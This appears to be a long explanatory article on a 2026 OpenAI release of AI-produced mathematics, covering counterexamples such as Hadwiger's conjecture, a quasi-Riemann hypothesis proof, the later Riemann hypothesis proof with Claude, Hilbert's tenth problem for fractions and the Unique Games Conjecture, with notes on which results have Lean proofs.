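Family 32 is a special case of the Hodge conjecture, which is about shapes defined by polynomial equations, often in many dimensions. Such a shape can contain smaller shapes that are also defined by polynomial equations. Each smaller shape leaves a trace in the topology of the larger one, the features that survive bending and stretching. Mathematicians can recognise which traces look as though they came from smaller shapes. The conjecture is that all of those traces do, if you allow combinations of several shapes with fractional weights.

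The manuscript deals only with CM abelian varieties, which are higher-dimensional relatives of a doughnut's surface that have an unusual amount of symmetry. By an earlier theorem of James Milne, a proof for these would also establish the related Tate conjecture for all abelian varieties over finite number systems, but the Millennium problem itself would stay open. The manuscript had no Lean proof when it was released. OpenAI notes in the repository that the result didn't come from its standard procedure, so it is an exception to "one prompt, one agent", like the zeta function theorem.

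Family 158, on colouring the plane, is an example of partial progress. It has a Lean formalization, so the model has proved that five colours are not enough, but whether the plane needs six or seven is still open.

Some families are harder to classify as full or partial solutions. Koebe conjectured that you can transform any region of the plane, without changing any angles, into one whose boundary consists only of circles and single points. According to 机器之心, family 71 settles the "existence part", with a Lean formalization. So such a transformation always exists, but there may be several that produce different regions. This is a full solution if you think the conjecture didn't include uniqueness, and a partial one if you think it did.

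### Counterexamples

A counterexample usually settles a conjecture in full, so the 78 counterexamples overlap with the full solutions. The best known is probably the counterexample to Hadwiger's conjecture in family 157.

A graph here is a set of points with lines between some of them. You colour the points so that no line has the same colour at both ends. Five points that are all linked to each other need five colours. But a graph can need a given number of colours without having that many points all linked to each other. A ring of five points needs three colours, even though no three of its points are all linked. You can still split the ring into three groups of neighbouring points (two, two and one) with a line between every pair of groups.

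Hadwiger conjectured that any graph that needs k colours contains k separate connected groups of points, with a line between every pair of groups. The case k = 5 implies the four-colour theorem for maps, because any drawing of a graph with five such groups on a flat page has lines that cross.

The model disproved the conjecture by constructing arbitrarily large graphs that need more colours than the number of groups allows. A weaker version, which makes colouring easier by letting a point take fractions of several colours, also fails. People had proved the conjecture only for small values of k, and many had expected it to hold for every k.

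Leech and colleagues found 78 families of counterexamples, and 机器之心 found about 50. The higher number is more plausible, because the lower one comes from a rough search of the summaries for words like "disprove" and "counterexample". Such a search can miss entries with other wording, such as "Borsuk's conjecture fails in dimension nine". In combinatorics, at least eight of the 37 families contain counterexamples, but only four of those have "counterexample" in their title.

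Most of the well-known results in algebra and operator algebras are disproofs, while proofs are more common in most other fields.

### Geometry: Mahler's conjecture

A convex shape is one without dents or holes. Every convex shape K that is symmetric about a central point has a dual, which consists of all points y for which x·y = x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ is at most 1 for every point x in K. (In n dimensions the sum has n terms.) Stretching K to twice its width halves the width of the dual, so the product of the two areas stays the same. The product therefore measures what kind of shape K is, regardless of its size.

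A square with corners at (±1, ±1) has area 4. Its dual is a diamond with area 2, so the product of the two areas is 8. A disc of radius 1 is its own dual, so its product is π², about 9.87. Mathematicians have long known that round shapes have the largest product in every dimension. Mahler conjectured in 1939 that no symmetric shape in n dimensions has a smaller product than the n-dimensional cube, whose product is 4ⁿ/n!, or 8 when n = 2.

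Mahler settled the two-dimensional case himself, but the three-dimensional case wasn't settled until 2020. One difficulty is that the cube shares the smallest product with other shapes. In three dimensions, the octahedron has the same product because it is the cube's dual, and in higher dimensions there are more such shapes. It would therefore be hard to handle them with an argument that gradually turns every shape into a cube.

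Family 87 has a Lean formalization and covers all dimensions. The model also proved the version for shapes without symmetry, where triangles and their higher-dimensional counterparts have the smallest product, and identified every shape that reaches the minimum.

### Algebra: two conjectures of Kaplansky

If the product of two ordinary numbers is zero, at least one of them is zero. In the mid-twentieth century, Irving Kaplansky asked when this also holds for sums of symmetries.

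A group is a collection of operations, such as rotations, that you can combine and undo. In a group algebra, you can also multiply operations by numbers and add the results, as in 2g + 3h, and multiply such sums by expanding the brackets. Suppose g turns over a playing card. Turning the card over twice has no effect, so g² = 1, where 1 stands for doing nothing. Then (1 + g)(1 − g) = 1 − g² = 0, although neither factor is zero.

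The product is zero here because g returns to the start after two steps. Kaplansky's zero-divisor conjecture is that two non-zero sums can multiply to zero only if the group has an operation like this, one other than doing nothing that returns to the start when repeated enough times. In family 196, the model disproved the conjecture with a group that has no such operation but still has two non-zero sums whose product is zero.

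Family 197 disproves another of Kaplansky's conjectures, that ab = 1 in a group algebra always implies ba = 1. It's easy to find other settings where this fails. For example, if you put a zero at the front of an endless list and then delete the first entry, you get the original list back. If you delete the first entry before adding the zero, the original first entry is lost. The counterexamples to both conjectures have Lean formalizations.

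Giles Gardam had already disproved a third conjecture from the same set in 2021 by finding a counterexample with the help of a computer search. These results may therefore have surprised some specialists less than the one on Hadwiger's conjecture did.

### Analysis: the Kakeya problem

In 1917 Sōichi Kakeya asked how little area a needle needs to turn all the way round on a flat surface. The area can be as small as you like, because the needle can slide back and forth through many thin, overlapping strips.

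The modern question is about sets that contain a needle of length one in every direction. These sets can have zero area or volume, so mathematicians measure their size by dimension instead. One way is to cover a set with small boxes of side ε and count how many are needed as ε shrinks. A line needs about 1/ε boxes, a filled square about 1/ε² and a solid cube about 1/ε³. The Kakeya conjecture is that a set with needles in every direction of n-dimensional space always has dimension n, which means it needs almost as many boxes as a solid would, even if it has no volume.

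Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl proved the three-dimensional case of the Kakeya conjecture, and Wang won a Fields Medal in July 2026 for this work. OpenAI's family 74 contains a stronger version of the three-dimensional statement and the original conjecture in four dimensions. 机器之心 lists no Lean formalization for this family and puts it among the results experts most urgently need to read.

Pearl (2026) reports in *OpenAI Trumpet's 3 More Math and Science Results* that OpenAI announced a proof for all dimensions on 26 October and handed it to experts it calls "shepherds" to complete. If that proof is correct, the four-dimensional result was the best available for less than three weeks.

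### Mathematical physics: entanglement on a grid

Some quantum systems are flat grids of particles in which each particle affects only its neighbours. A square region L particles wide contains L² particles, but only about 4L of them are at its edge. Particles inside the square can be entangled with those outside, which means that you can't fully describe one part without the other. For a typical quantum state, the amount of entanglement grows in proportion to L², the number of particles inside.

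Physicists expect much less entanglement in the lowest-energy state if the system has a gap, meaning that disturbing it takes at least some fixed amount of energy. The entanglement should then grow only with the length of the region's edge, like L. This is called the area law because the boundary of a region in three dimensions is a surface.

The law would help people simulate materials. Describing an arbitrary state of 100 two-state particles takes 2¹⁰⁰ numbers, far more than any computer can store. When the particles have little entanglement, a network of small tables, called a tensor network, is often enough. Matthew Hastings proved the law in 2007 for particles in a line, but proving it for grids is much harder.

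Family 265 is titled "Area laws and tensor networks for two-dimensional gapped systems". People had already proved an area law for some special kinds of grid, so it matters a lot whether the argument covers every gapped system or needs further assumptions.

### A technique in two distant problems

Roman Sauer found one of his own techniques in two of the solutions, families 207 and 335. In his reaction for Proofs and Prompts, he describes it as replacing a manifold with "a certain measurable foliated object". A manifold is a space that looks flat close up, like the surface of the Earth. A foliated object consists of many layers, like the pages of a book. "Measurable" means, roughly, that you can cut it up and rearrange it without keeping the pieces smooth, which gives you more freedom than the original manifold does.

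The idea comes from ergodic theory, which studies how systems behave on average over long periods. Sauer and Sabine Braun used it in a paper about curvature, and Hannah Alpert extended their work. Both papers appear in OpenAI's solutions, so the technique's origin seems to be acknowledged in this case.

Sauer doesn't name the two problems but says they "could not be farther apart". OpenAI's catalogue is mostly ordered by field. Family 206 is about lattices and family 210 about representations of groups, both topics in algebra, while families 344 and 345 are about curved spaces. So 207 is probably a problem in algebra and 335 one in geometry.

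As with the unit-distance construction in May, a model used known tools where specialists hadn't thought to try them. Sauer called the solutions "deeply creative", but he wrote this within two days of the release and was describing only two of the 372 families.

### How important are the results?

As Actu Alt Plus points out, the number of families in a field doesn't show how important they are. Specialists can judge that better. Xiaolei Wu looked through the group theory results and recognised almost all the major open problems in his field, though the Whitehead conjecture was notably absent. One of those he recognised was the Boone–Higman conjecture, which connects the existence of an algorithm for calculating in a group with the kinds of larger group that group fits inside. Wilton counted at least 13 problems that he cares about a lot. Neither had yet studied the proofs, but they could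 judge the importance of the problems without doing so.

Wu also saw people claim that the solved problems in their own fields weren't so important after all. Some may be right, since the release also contains narrow technical questions, but a problem doesn't become less important because an AI solved it.

Leech and colleagues think that at least three of the results are at the level of a Fields Medal. The release covers 90 of the 500 problems on the website Proof Atlas that AI models rank as the most important. The models' scores, and therefore the top 500, depend heavily on their instructions. For example, the instructions could fix the Riemann hypothesis at 100 and a typical Erdős problem at 10, and give no extra points for age or difficulty alone. Models also learn about problems from what people write, so they may overrate the ones that people discuss most. The results on these 90 problems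 are "apparent proofs", and some may be wrong.

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them, rather than by an AI's opinion. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the six months before the analysis came out on 2 December 2026. That is more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the previous record for a single year was four. Counting mentions favours problems that are old, have a well-known name or belong to a large field, but this bias also applies to earlier years, so it can't easily explain such a large jump.

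The 32 also include work from outside the October release. Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November, and OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result from September almost certainly counts too. This leaves at most 30 for the October release. The release solved 18% of the Proof Atlas list. If it solved the same share of the top 100, it would account for about 18 of the 32, a little over half. This is a rough guess, because the two lists rank problems differently.

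djbinder also tested the idea that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, which Timothy Gowers had found easier to imagine than an AI proof when he first heard about the unit-distance result. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results over the past decade. The 21% in OpenAI's release is almost the same as the AI figure. So most of what AI has produced consists of general proofs, and its share of counterexamples is, if anything, slightly lower than people's.

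Aaronson knows of no direct practical uses for any of the results. For example, the release includes a faster method for computing the Fourier transform, which engineers use to break signals into frequencies, but the speedup is far too small to matter on a real computer. He expects some of the ideas to become useful once mathematicians understand them.

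## What was proved about prime numbers and equations?

In October 2026, OpenAI's model proved that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, which limits how irregularly the primes can be distributed. About six weeks later, Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the full Riemann hypothesis and its generalization to Dirichlet L-functions. For all of these functions, the November theorem is stronger than the October one. The October proof is still useful because it is short enough for people to study and its method also works for some functions the November theorem doesn't cover.

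The release also has results on elliptic curves and on Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions. These results are much less certain than the zeta function theorem.

### The zeta function and its zeros

For any number s above 1, the zeta function is the infinite sum ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …. At s = 2, for example, it equals π²/6, or about 1.64. In the eighteenth century Leonhard Euler found that the same function is a product with one factor for each prime:

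ζ(s) = 1/(1 − 1/2^s) × 1/(1 − 1/3^s) × 1/(1 − 1/5^s) × …

Multiplying this out gives each term of the sum exactly once, because every whole number factors into primes in only one way. This is why we can learn about the primes from a sum over all whole numbers.

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann extended the function to complex numbers s = a + bi, where a is the real part. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. All its other zeros have real parts between 0 and 1, a region called the critical strip. The two nearest the real axis are at about 1/2 + 14.13i and 1/2 − 14.13i. The Riemann hypothesis is that every zero in the strip has real part exactly 1/2.

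An exact formula expresses the count of primes up to x, suitably weighted, as a smooth main term plus a sum of waves, one for each zero. The height of the wave from a zero with real part β grows like x^β. A single zero with real part 0.99 would therefore make the count fluctuate far more than all the zeros with real part 1/2 do.

In 1896 Jacques Hadamard and Charles-Jean de la Vallée Poussin independently showed that no zero lies on the line with real part 1. This was enough to prove the prime number theorem, which gives the approximate number of primes up to x. Later mathematicians excluded zeros from a thin region next to that line. But the region gets narrower higher up in the strip, so there could still have been zeros with real parts closer and closer to 1.

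The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is that all the zeros have real parts no greater than some fixed number below 1. Before October, nobody had proved this for any such number, not even 0.999999. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic's Claude had made a different kind of progress by raising the proven share of zeros on the centre line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Almost a third of the zeros could still, in principle, have been anywhere in the strip.

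OpenAI's manuscript, dated 30 September, gives 7/8 as the upper limit on the real parts of the zeros. If s is a zero in the strip, 1 − s is one too. A zero with real part below 1/8 would therefore have a partner with real part above 7/8, so the theorem excludes those as well. Leech and colleagues point out that the two exclusions together remove a quarter of the strip.

### What does this say about counting primes?

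The usual estimate for the number of primes up to x is the logarithmic integral li(x), the area under the curve 1/log t from t = 2 to t = x. It treats a number near t as having a 1/log t chance of being prime. Ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, the 7/8 theorem implies that this estimate is off by at most x^(7/8), and the Riemann hypothesis would lower that bound to x^(1/2).

People have calculated the exact number of primes up to 10²⁴, so we can compare the limits with the real error.

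| At x = 10²⁴ | Size | Share of the primes up to x |
|---|---|---|
| Number of primes | 1.84 × 10²² | 100% |
| Error limit from 7/8 | about 10²¹ | about 5% |
| Error limit from 1/2 | about 10¹² | about 1 in 18 billion |
| Actual error of li(x) | 1.7 × 10¹⁰ | about 1 in a trillion |

An error of 5% isn't impressive, but the limit improves quickly as x grows. At x = 10⁸⁰, x^(7/8) is about 0.000002% of the number of primes. With the older results, the possible error also shrank as a share of the primes, but more slowly than any fixed power of x.

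In many proofs in number theory, any fixed power is enough. So Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University, who called the implications "staggering", told Quanta Magazine (*AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?*, 2026) that, in a sense, most consequences of the Riemann hypothesis already follow from the weaker version.

### Dirichlet L-functions and Siegel zeros

The zeta function treats all primes alike. To study primes that leave a particular remainder when divided by a fixed number, called the modulus, you need the functions that Peter Gustav Lejeune Dirichlet introduced in the 1830s. One of them, with modulus 4, is 1 − 1/3^s + 1/5^s − 1/7^s + …, where a number's sign depends on its remainder after division by 4. It helps mathematicians compare the primes that leave remainder 1 with those that leave remainder 3. Below 100, there are 11 of the first kind and 13 of the second.

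The October theorem gives the same limit of 7/8 for every Dirichlet L-function, whatever its modulus. This settles whether these functions can have a Siegel zero, a real zero extremely close to 1, which is a problem that doesn't arise for zeta. Lu, Zaman and Zhao (2026) give the standard older result in *Numerical Computations Concerning Landau–Siegel Zeros*. For each modulus q, a thin region near real part 1 contains no zeros, except possibly one Siegel zero. The region's width shrinks in proportion to 1/log q.

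If there were a Siegel zero, almost all primes up to some enormous size would share half of the possible remainders when divided by a certain number, and very few would leave the other half. Few mathematicians thought this happened, but proofs had to allow for it. Some theorems needed one argument that assumed Siegel zeros exist and another that assumed they don't. Others contained a constant that nobody could calculate, because its value depended on a zero that might not exist.

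Lu and colleagues used a computer to check the L-functions that could have such a zero, for moduli q up to 10¹⁰, and found no real zero above 1 − 1/(5 log q). At the top of their range, this excludes real zeros above about 0.991. The theorem's fixed limit of 7/8 applies to every modulus, which no computation could check. This rules out Siegel zeros, because they would have to get closer and closer to 1 as the modulus grows.

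*What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) lists another consequence, Ivan Vinogradov's conjecture about the remainders of squares. If you divide the square numbers by 23, the remainders include 1, 2, 3 and 4 but never 5, so 5 is the smallest missing number, or "non-residue". Vinogradov conjectured that the smallest non-residue grows more slowly than any fixed power of the prime you divide by. Computer scientists can use related facts to remove the randomness from some tests for primes. Leech and colleagues see no practical benefit in this, because the random versions are already fast.

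### How does the proof work?

The argument starts from the Möbius function μ(n), which is 0 if n is divisible by a square larger than 1. Otherwise, μ(n) is 1 if n has an even number of prime factors and −1 if n has an odd number. For n from 1 to 10, the values are 1, −1, −1, 0, −1, 1, −1, 0, 0 and 1, which add up to −1.

The sum of the terms μ(n)/n^s is 1/ζ(s), which becomes infinite wherever ζ(s) is zero. If the running total of μ(n) up to x grows no faster than about x^(7/8), this sum has a finite value whenever the real part of s is above 7/8, so ζ can't be zero there. The task is therefore to show that the 1s and −1s among the values of μ(n) cancel well enough to keep the running total within that bound.

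It's very hard to control this total by itself, so the model made it part of a large family. To do this, it worked with the Eisenstein integers, which form a triangular grid in the complex plane, instead of the ordinary whole numbers. Each total in the family sums μ(n) times a "sextic symbol", which depends on n and a second number u. For a prime n, the symbol describes how far u is from being a sixth power when you only look at remainders after division by n. If u is a sixth power, the symbol is 1 for almost every n, and the total is nearly a copy of the original.

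There are many sixth powers, so if the original total were large, many other totals in the family would be large too. It is therefore enough to show that the squares of these totals are small on average. Number theorists call an inequality that does this a large sieve, because it shows that only a few members of a family can be large.

The general sieve for sextic symbols is too weak here. According to Xie, the model got round the problem in three steps. It first used Poisson summation, which replaces a sum over u with a sum over frequencies, producing Gauss sums of the sextic symbols. (A Gauss sum adds up points on a circle, with weights from a symbol.) It then used an older identity to absorb μ(n) and turn these into cubic Gauss sums. Finally, it used the cubic theta function, which Tomio Kubota and Samuel Patterson had studied and whose coefficients are cubic Gauss sums. A symmetry of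 this function turns the sextic family into a quadratic one, and quadratic symbols have a much stronger sieve.

Leech and colleagues write that the paper proves a new sieve. They probably mean the averaged bound for the sextic family, which combines the older sieves with the symmetry. Xie found no earlier use of that symmetry to bound sums of μ(n), but his survey relied on an AI to read each family and search the literature, so he could have missed one.

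The model first got a limit of 11/12, then lowered it to 7/8 in a second part of the paper. To return to ordinary numbers, it used a factorization that *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) also sets out. The zeta function of the Eisenstein integers is the ordinary zeta function times one Dirichlet L-function. Any zero of either factor to the right of 7/8 is also a zero of the product, so if the product has no zeros there, neither factor does.

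Mathematicians had long expected a proof to need new concepts. Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology told Quanta Magazine that this one is "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Some of those ideas came from his work with Radziwiłł on cubic Gauss sums.

### How sure is it, and how good is it?

OpenAI has a complete Lean proof, and Leech and colleagues link to an outside replication of the check. The manuscript's main theorem is broader than the Lean result because it also covers the finite-order Hecke L-functions of the Eisenstein integers, the counterparts of Dirichlet's functions in that number system. According to *A conditional bound Λ ≤ 0.13963 for the de Bruijn–Newman constant* (2026), OpenAI describes the formalization as covering the statements for zeta and Dirichlet L-functions and does not mention the Hecke ones. So the model has proved the part about ordinary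 primes, but the part about Hecke L-functions depends on the written argument and on how well specialists have understood it.

Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said the result would be "an instant Fields Medal, no questions asked" for a human, as quoted in The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026). Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford University called it AI's most significant achievement in mathematics so far.

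The number theorist Frank Calegari described the result in his October digest as a strong intermediate result that "no one ever imagined would be proved without also getting RH". People had expected that any idea good enough to exclude a whole strip would also reach the centre line, which helps explain why so few had worked on the weaker statement for its own sake. The October method excludes a strip without reaching the centre line.

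### The full Riemann hypothesis in November

Alpöge announced the proof of the full hypothesis on 20 November. According to *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026), he released it as about 17 million lines of Lean covering both the original and the generalized hypothesis. The Lean and Mathlib communities verified it within days. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that a week earlier forecasters had still expected a proof in 2035.

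Calegari wrote on his blog, in *Initial Thoughts on RH* (Persiflage, 2026), that Alpöge was adept at getting new theorems out of AI, but that he didn't know how much of this was skill and how much was access to better models and more computing. He looked forward to learning about the proof "as we collectively come to understand it", since a computer had confirmed it was correct before mathematicians had absorbed its ideas.

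On the same day, the mathematician Ravi Vakil announced on his blog that Alessandro Masullo had a separate proof of the generalized hypothesis. Masullo's manuscript is 940 pages long and, by his own account, far from ready. Calegari thought the post was a mistake, because Vakil is president of the American Mathematical Society and seemed to endorse the work. He also disliked how the press made it into a "battle" between humans and machines.

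For zeta and Dirichlet L-functions, the October results are now out of date. The limit is 1/2 instead of 7/8, the error in counting primes is about x^(1/2), and there are still no Siegel zeros. Some work that used the October theorem is out of date for the same reason. For example, the paper on the de Bruijn–Newman constant used the theorem to show that the constant is at most 0.13963. The constant is now known to be exactly 0, because the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to it being at most 0 and mathematicians already knew that it can't be negative.

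The October method does better beyond Dirichlet L-functions. Many number fields have zeta functions that don't split into Dirichlet L-functions, so the November theorem doesn't determine where their zeros are. *Zero-free half-planes for Hecke L-functions over number fields and Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Cureton and Thorner extended OpenAI's method to every number field, with a limit of 31/32. They generated and verified their proof for these zeta functions with a program called AxiomProver, according to *Averages of Artin characters and their relation to the Davenport–Heilbronn theorem* (2026).

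People can also read the October proof, and mathematicians are already shortening it. In *Proof of Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using ℚ(i)*, Ji (2026) replaces the triangular grid with the square grid of Gaussian integers. This argument is meant to be easier to follow, but it gives a weaker limit of 599/600.

### Elliptic curves: how many have infinitely many points?

An elliptic curve is given by an equation such as y² = x³ − 2, and number theorists want to find its rational points, the solutions in which x and y are both fractions. One is x = 3, y = 5. The tangent to the curve at this point meets the curve again at another rational point, x = 129/100, y = 383/1000. Repeating this step from each new point gives infinitely many rational points.

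The rank of a curve is the number of independent starting points you need to produce all its rational points, apart from a finite number. The curve y² = x³ − 2 has rank 1. A curve of rank 0 has only finitely many rational points. Nobody has proved that any method finds the rank of every curve.

In the 1960s Bryan Birch and Peter Swinnerton-Dyer proposed a way to find the rank. For each prime p, you count the equation's solutions when only remainders after division by p matter, then combine the counts into an L-function for the curve. They conjectured that the rank equals the number of times this function vanishes at s = 1, so the function doesn't vanish there for rank 0, vanishes once for rank 1, and so on. Proving this for every curve would earn a Millennium Prize.

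A more precise version of the conjecture, the full Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer formula, predicts the first non-zero coefficient of the L-function at s = 1 from several properties of the curve. One of these is the size of the Tate–Shafarevich group, which counts related equations that have solutions in the real numbers and pass every test based on remainders, but have no solution in fractions.

Xie lists OpenAI's family 002 as "Full BSD formula from low Selmer corank". Tests of this kind give an upper limit for the rank, called the Selmer corank. It is often easier to study than the rank because you don't have to find any points. The title suggests that if the corank is low, presumably 0 or 1, the whole formula holds. Xie reports that the argument adds variables from Iwasawa theory, which studies a curve over an infinite tower of number systems, and sets them to zero at the end to return to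 the original curve.

Such a theorem would cover most members of some important families, each made up of the quadratic twists of a single curve. The twist of y² = x³ − x by a whole number d is dy² = x³ − x. These twists answer the ancient question of whether a right-angled triangle with area d can have sides that are all whole numbers or fractions. It can exactly when the twist by d has infinitely many rational points. The triangle with sides 3, 4 and 5 has area 6, and the one with sides 3/2, 20/3 and 41/6 has area 5. No such triangle has area 1, 2 or 3.

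In 1979 Dorian Goldfeld conjectured that the average rank of a curve's twists is 1/2. The usual form of the conjecture is that, in the long run, half the twists have rank 0, half have rank 1, and 0% have higher rank. Twists of higher rank can still exist, such as the twist of y² = x³ − x by 34, which has rank 2.

Alexander Smith had already shown that, for a wide class of curves, almost all twists have a Selmer corank of 0 or 1, with half in each group. A corank of 0 forces the rank to be 0, but a corank of 1 only allows a rank of 1, and someone still has to prove that the points exist. A theorem like the one in family 002 would fill this gap and give the full formula for almost all twists. That is probably how family 002 connects to family 006, which concerns Goldfeld's conjecture.

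It is unclear whether either family has a complete Lean proof, so both are best treated as claims for now. Even if both are correct, the Millennium problem is still open, because "almost all twists" leaves out infinitely many curves, including the high-rank curves that mathematicians know least about.

### Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions

In its original form, Hilbert's tenth problem is to find a procedure that decides whether any given polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a solution in whole numbers. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no such procedure exists, building on work by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson. Together they showed that for any computer program, there is an equation that has a solution exactly when the program eventually stops. A procedure that worked for every equation could therefore also tell whether any given program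 stops, and Alan Turing had shown in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

This doesn't settle the question for fractions. An equation can have a solution in fractions but none in whole numbers, as 2x = 1 does. You can turn a question about fractions into one about whole numbers by writing each unknown as a/b, so an algorithm for whole numbers would also have worked for fractions. But the lack of one doesn't rule out an algorithm for fractions alone.

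The obvious approach is to find equations that force a fraction to be a whole number. Equations can express some conditions like this. For example, a fraction t is zero or positive exactly when t = a² + b² + c² + d² has a solution in fractions. If similar equations described the whole numbers, you could add them to any equation, once for each unknown. An algorithm for fractions would then also solve the whole-number problem, which no algorithm can do.

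Nobody has found such a description, and one may not exist. Barry Mazur conjectured in the 1990s that the real points that an equation's fractional solutions come arbitrarily close to always form finitely many connected pieces. The whole numbers form infinitely many separate pieces on the number line, so if Mazur is right, no equation can single them out in this way.

The model's 62-page manuscript does not need a description. It assumes that there is an algorithm for fractions and uses it to decide whether an equation f = 0 has a solution in whole numbers. Two searches run side by side. One tries whole numbers and stops if it finds a solution. The other uses the algorithm to test longer and longer finite lists of conditions about fractions, all of which would hold if f = 0 had a whole-number solution. If a list fails, there is no whole-number solution.

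The difficult part is to show that one of the searches always stops. This requires ruling out the case where every list passes the test but f = 0 has no solution in whole numbers. By the compactness theorem from logic, if every finite part of an infinite list of conditions can hold, the whole list can hold together. But the conditions may hold together only in a larger number system that contains infinitely large "whole numbers", and a solution made of those would be useless.

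The model used an elliptic curve to exclude them. The conditions match each number in the supposed solution with a point on a fixed curve of rank 1. A point's position, counted in steps from a starting point P, stands for a whole number n. As n increases, the fractions in the points' coordinates get longer, and their number of digits generally grows like n². For example, on y² = x³ − 2 (not the curve in the proof), the numerator of x has one digit at P, three at 2P and ten at 4P.

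Other conditions in the list limit the length of the same fractions to a fixed multiple of B, where B measures the size of the largest n involved. So B² is at most a fixed multiple of B, which is impossible if B is infinitely large. The solution must therefore consist of ordinary whole numbers, and the search that tries them out will eventually find it.

The procedure runs the supposed algorithm a finite number of times in each case, but no single limit covers every case. This is why the argument is compatible with Mazur's conjecture, which a single equation defining the whole numbers among the fractions would have contradicted. If the argument is correct, deciding whether an equation has a solution in fractions is as hard as deciding whether a program stops, even for polynomials of degree four or less.

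Leech and colleagues cite Aaronson's view that this was arguably the biggest open problem of its kind. Xie classifies the approach as new and found no earlier proof with the same structure. But he recorded no Lean formalization on 11 October, so it would be wrong to call the problem solved based on the manuscript alone.

This proof relies on two other manuscripts. "Fontaine–Mazur modularity at the prime 2" belongs to the same area as the theorem Andrew Wiles used to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. The model needed modularity to limit the size of certain fractions. "A pointwise 2-converse for elliptic curves with rational two-torsion" is about getting from Selmer coranks to actual points, as in the work on Goldfeld's conjecture. "Pointwise" presumably means that it applies to each curve separately, since a result about almost all curves wouldn't be enough for this proof. The model used it to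 exclude part of the Tate–Shafarevich group.

Both were unverified when Xie wrote his survey. An error in either could leave a gap in the proof about fractions, even if all 62 pages of the main manuscript are correct, so a specialist checking the result would do well to start with these two.

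## What was proved about the limits of computation?

OpenAI's model proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which determines how closely fast algorithms can approximate the best answer to many kinds of problem. It also proved that random numbers never save a computer more than a constant factor of memory. Both results have Lean proofs. The release's faster methods of multiplying numbers and computing Fourier transforms, and its result on quantum operations, are best treated as claims for now because it is unclear whether they have complete Lean proofs. On 26 October, almost three weeks after the release, OpenAI announced that its AI had also refuted the exponential time hypothesis, an assumption behind hundreds of other theorems.

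### What is a unique game?

A unique game consists of variables and constraints. Each constraint links two variables, and once you choose a value for either one, only one value of the other satisfies the constraint.

Suppose x, y and z can each be 0, 1 or 2, and addition wraps around, so 2 + 1 = 0. The constraints are y = x + 1, z = y + 1 and z = x + 1. The first two give z = x + 2, which contradicts the third, so no choice satisfies all three. But x = 0, y = 1 and z = 2 satisfies the first two.

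If the third constraint were z = x + 2 instead, you could easily satisfy all the constraints. You would pick a value for x and work out the rest from the constraints. This method works for games of any size, but only if a perfect solution exists. If even 1% of the constraints have to fail, you don't know which ones, and following a single bad constraint gives you a wrong value that you then use to work out many others.

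In 2002 Subhash Khot conjectured that no fast algorithm overcomes this difficulty. More precisely, he conjectured that for any small ε and δ, it is NP-hard to tell games where you can satisfy at least 1 − ε of the constraints from games where you can satisfy at most δ of them, as long as the variables have enough possible values. If ε and δ are both 1%, the task is to tell a game that is at least 99% satisfiable from one that is at most 1% satisfiable.

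A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. "Fast" means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. Most computer scientists think no NP-hard problem has a fast algorithm, which is the conjecture P ≠ NP. All the hardness results here depend on that conjecture.

Specialists disagreed about whether Khot was right. In 2018 a series of papers got halfway to a proof by showing that it is NP-hard to tell games where you can satisfy half the constraints from games where you can satisfy almost none. In *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, Gasarch (2026) recalls that in January he still thought a full proof was 10 to 20 years away.

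### What does the theorem settle?

The best-known consequence is about Max-Cut, the problem of dividing a network's points into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. Finding the best division is NP-hard, so people look for algorithms that guarantee a good one. Assigning each point to a group by coin toss cuts half of the links on average.

In the 1990s Michel Goemans and David Williamson found a much better method. It gives each point an arrow of length one instead of a group, and turns the arrows so that those of linked points face away from each other as much as possible. Choosing the arrows' directions is a semidefinite program, a type of problem that computers can solve quickly. A random flat cut through the centre then splits the arrows into two groups.

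For a ring of five points, each arrow is at 144 degrees to its neighbours. A random cut separates two arrows at that angle with probability 144/180, or 0.8, so it cuts four of the five links on average, which is the most any division can cut. Other networks are less favourable. The worst angle is about 134 degrees, which is why the method guarantees cutting only at least 0.878 times as many links as the best division.

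People tried for years to beat 0.878, knowing only that guaranteeing more than 16/17, about 0.941, is NP-hard. In 2004 Khot and three colleagues showed that if the Unique Games Conjecture is true, any guarantee above 0.878 is NP-hard too. Their proof also relied on a second conjecture, which others proved soon afterwards. In 2008 Prasad Raghavendra extended the result to every constraint satisfaction problem, meaning any problem where you try to satisfy as many local rules as possible. If the Unique Games Conjecture is true, a standard semidefinite program gives the best guarantee that a fast algorithm can achieve for each of these problems, unless P = NP.

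Since the model proved the conjecture, all these results now hold without having to assume it. This progress is rather discouraging for people who design algorithms, but they now know which ones to stop looking for.

OpenAI also released manuscripts that prove some of the consequences directly. The *OpenAI Math Collection* lists one for Max-Cut and one for Vertex Cover, the problem of finding the smallest set of points that touches every link. A simple method finds a set at most twice as large as necessary, and according to the manuscript, guaranteeing any factor better than two is NP-hard. Other manuscripts deal with problems where no fixed factor is achievable. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz wrote, in messages that her husband, Aaronson, posted on his blog, that there are also direct proofs for all constraint satisfaction problems.

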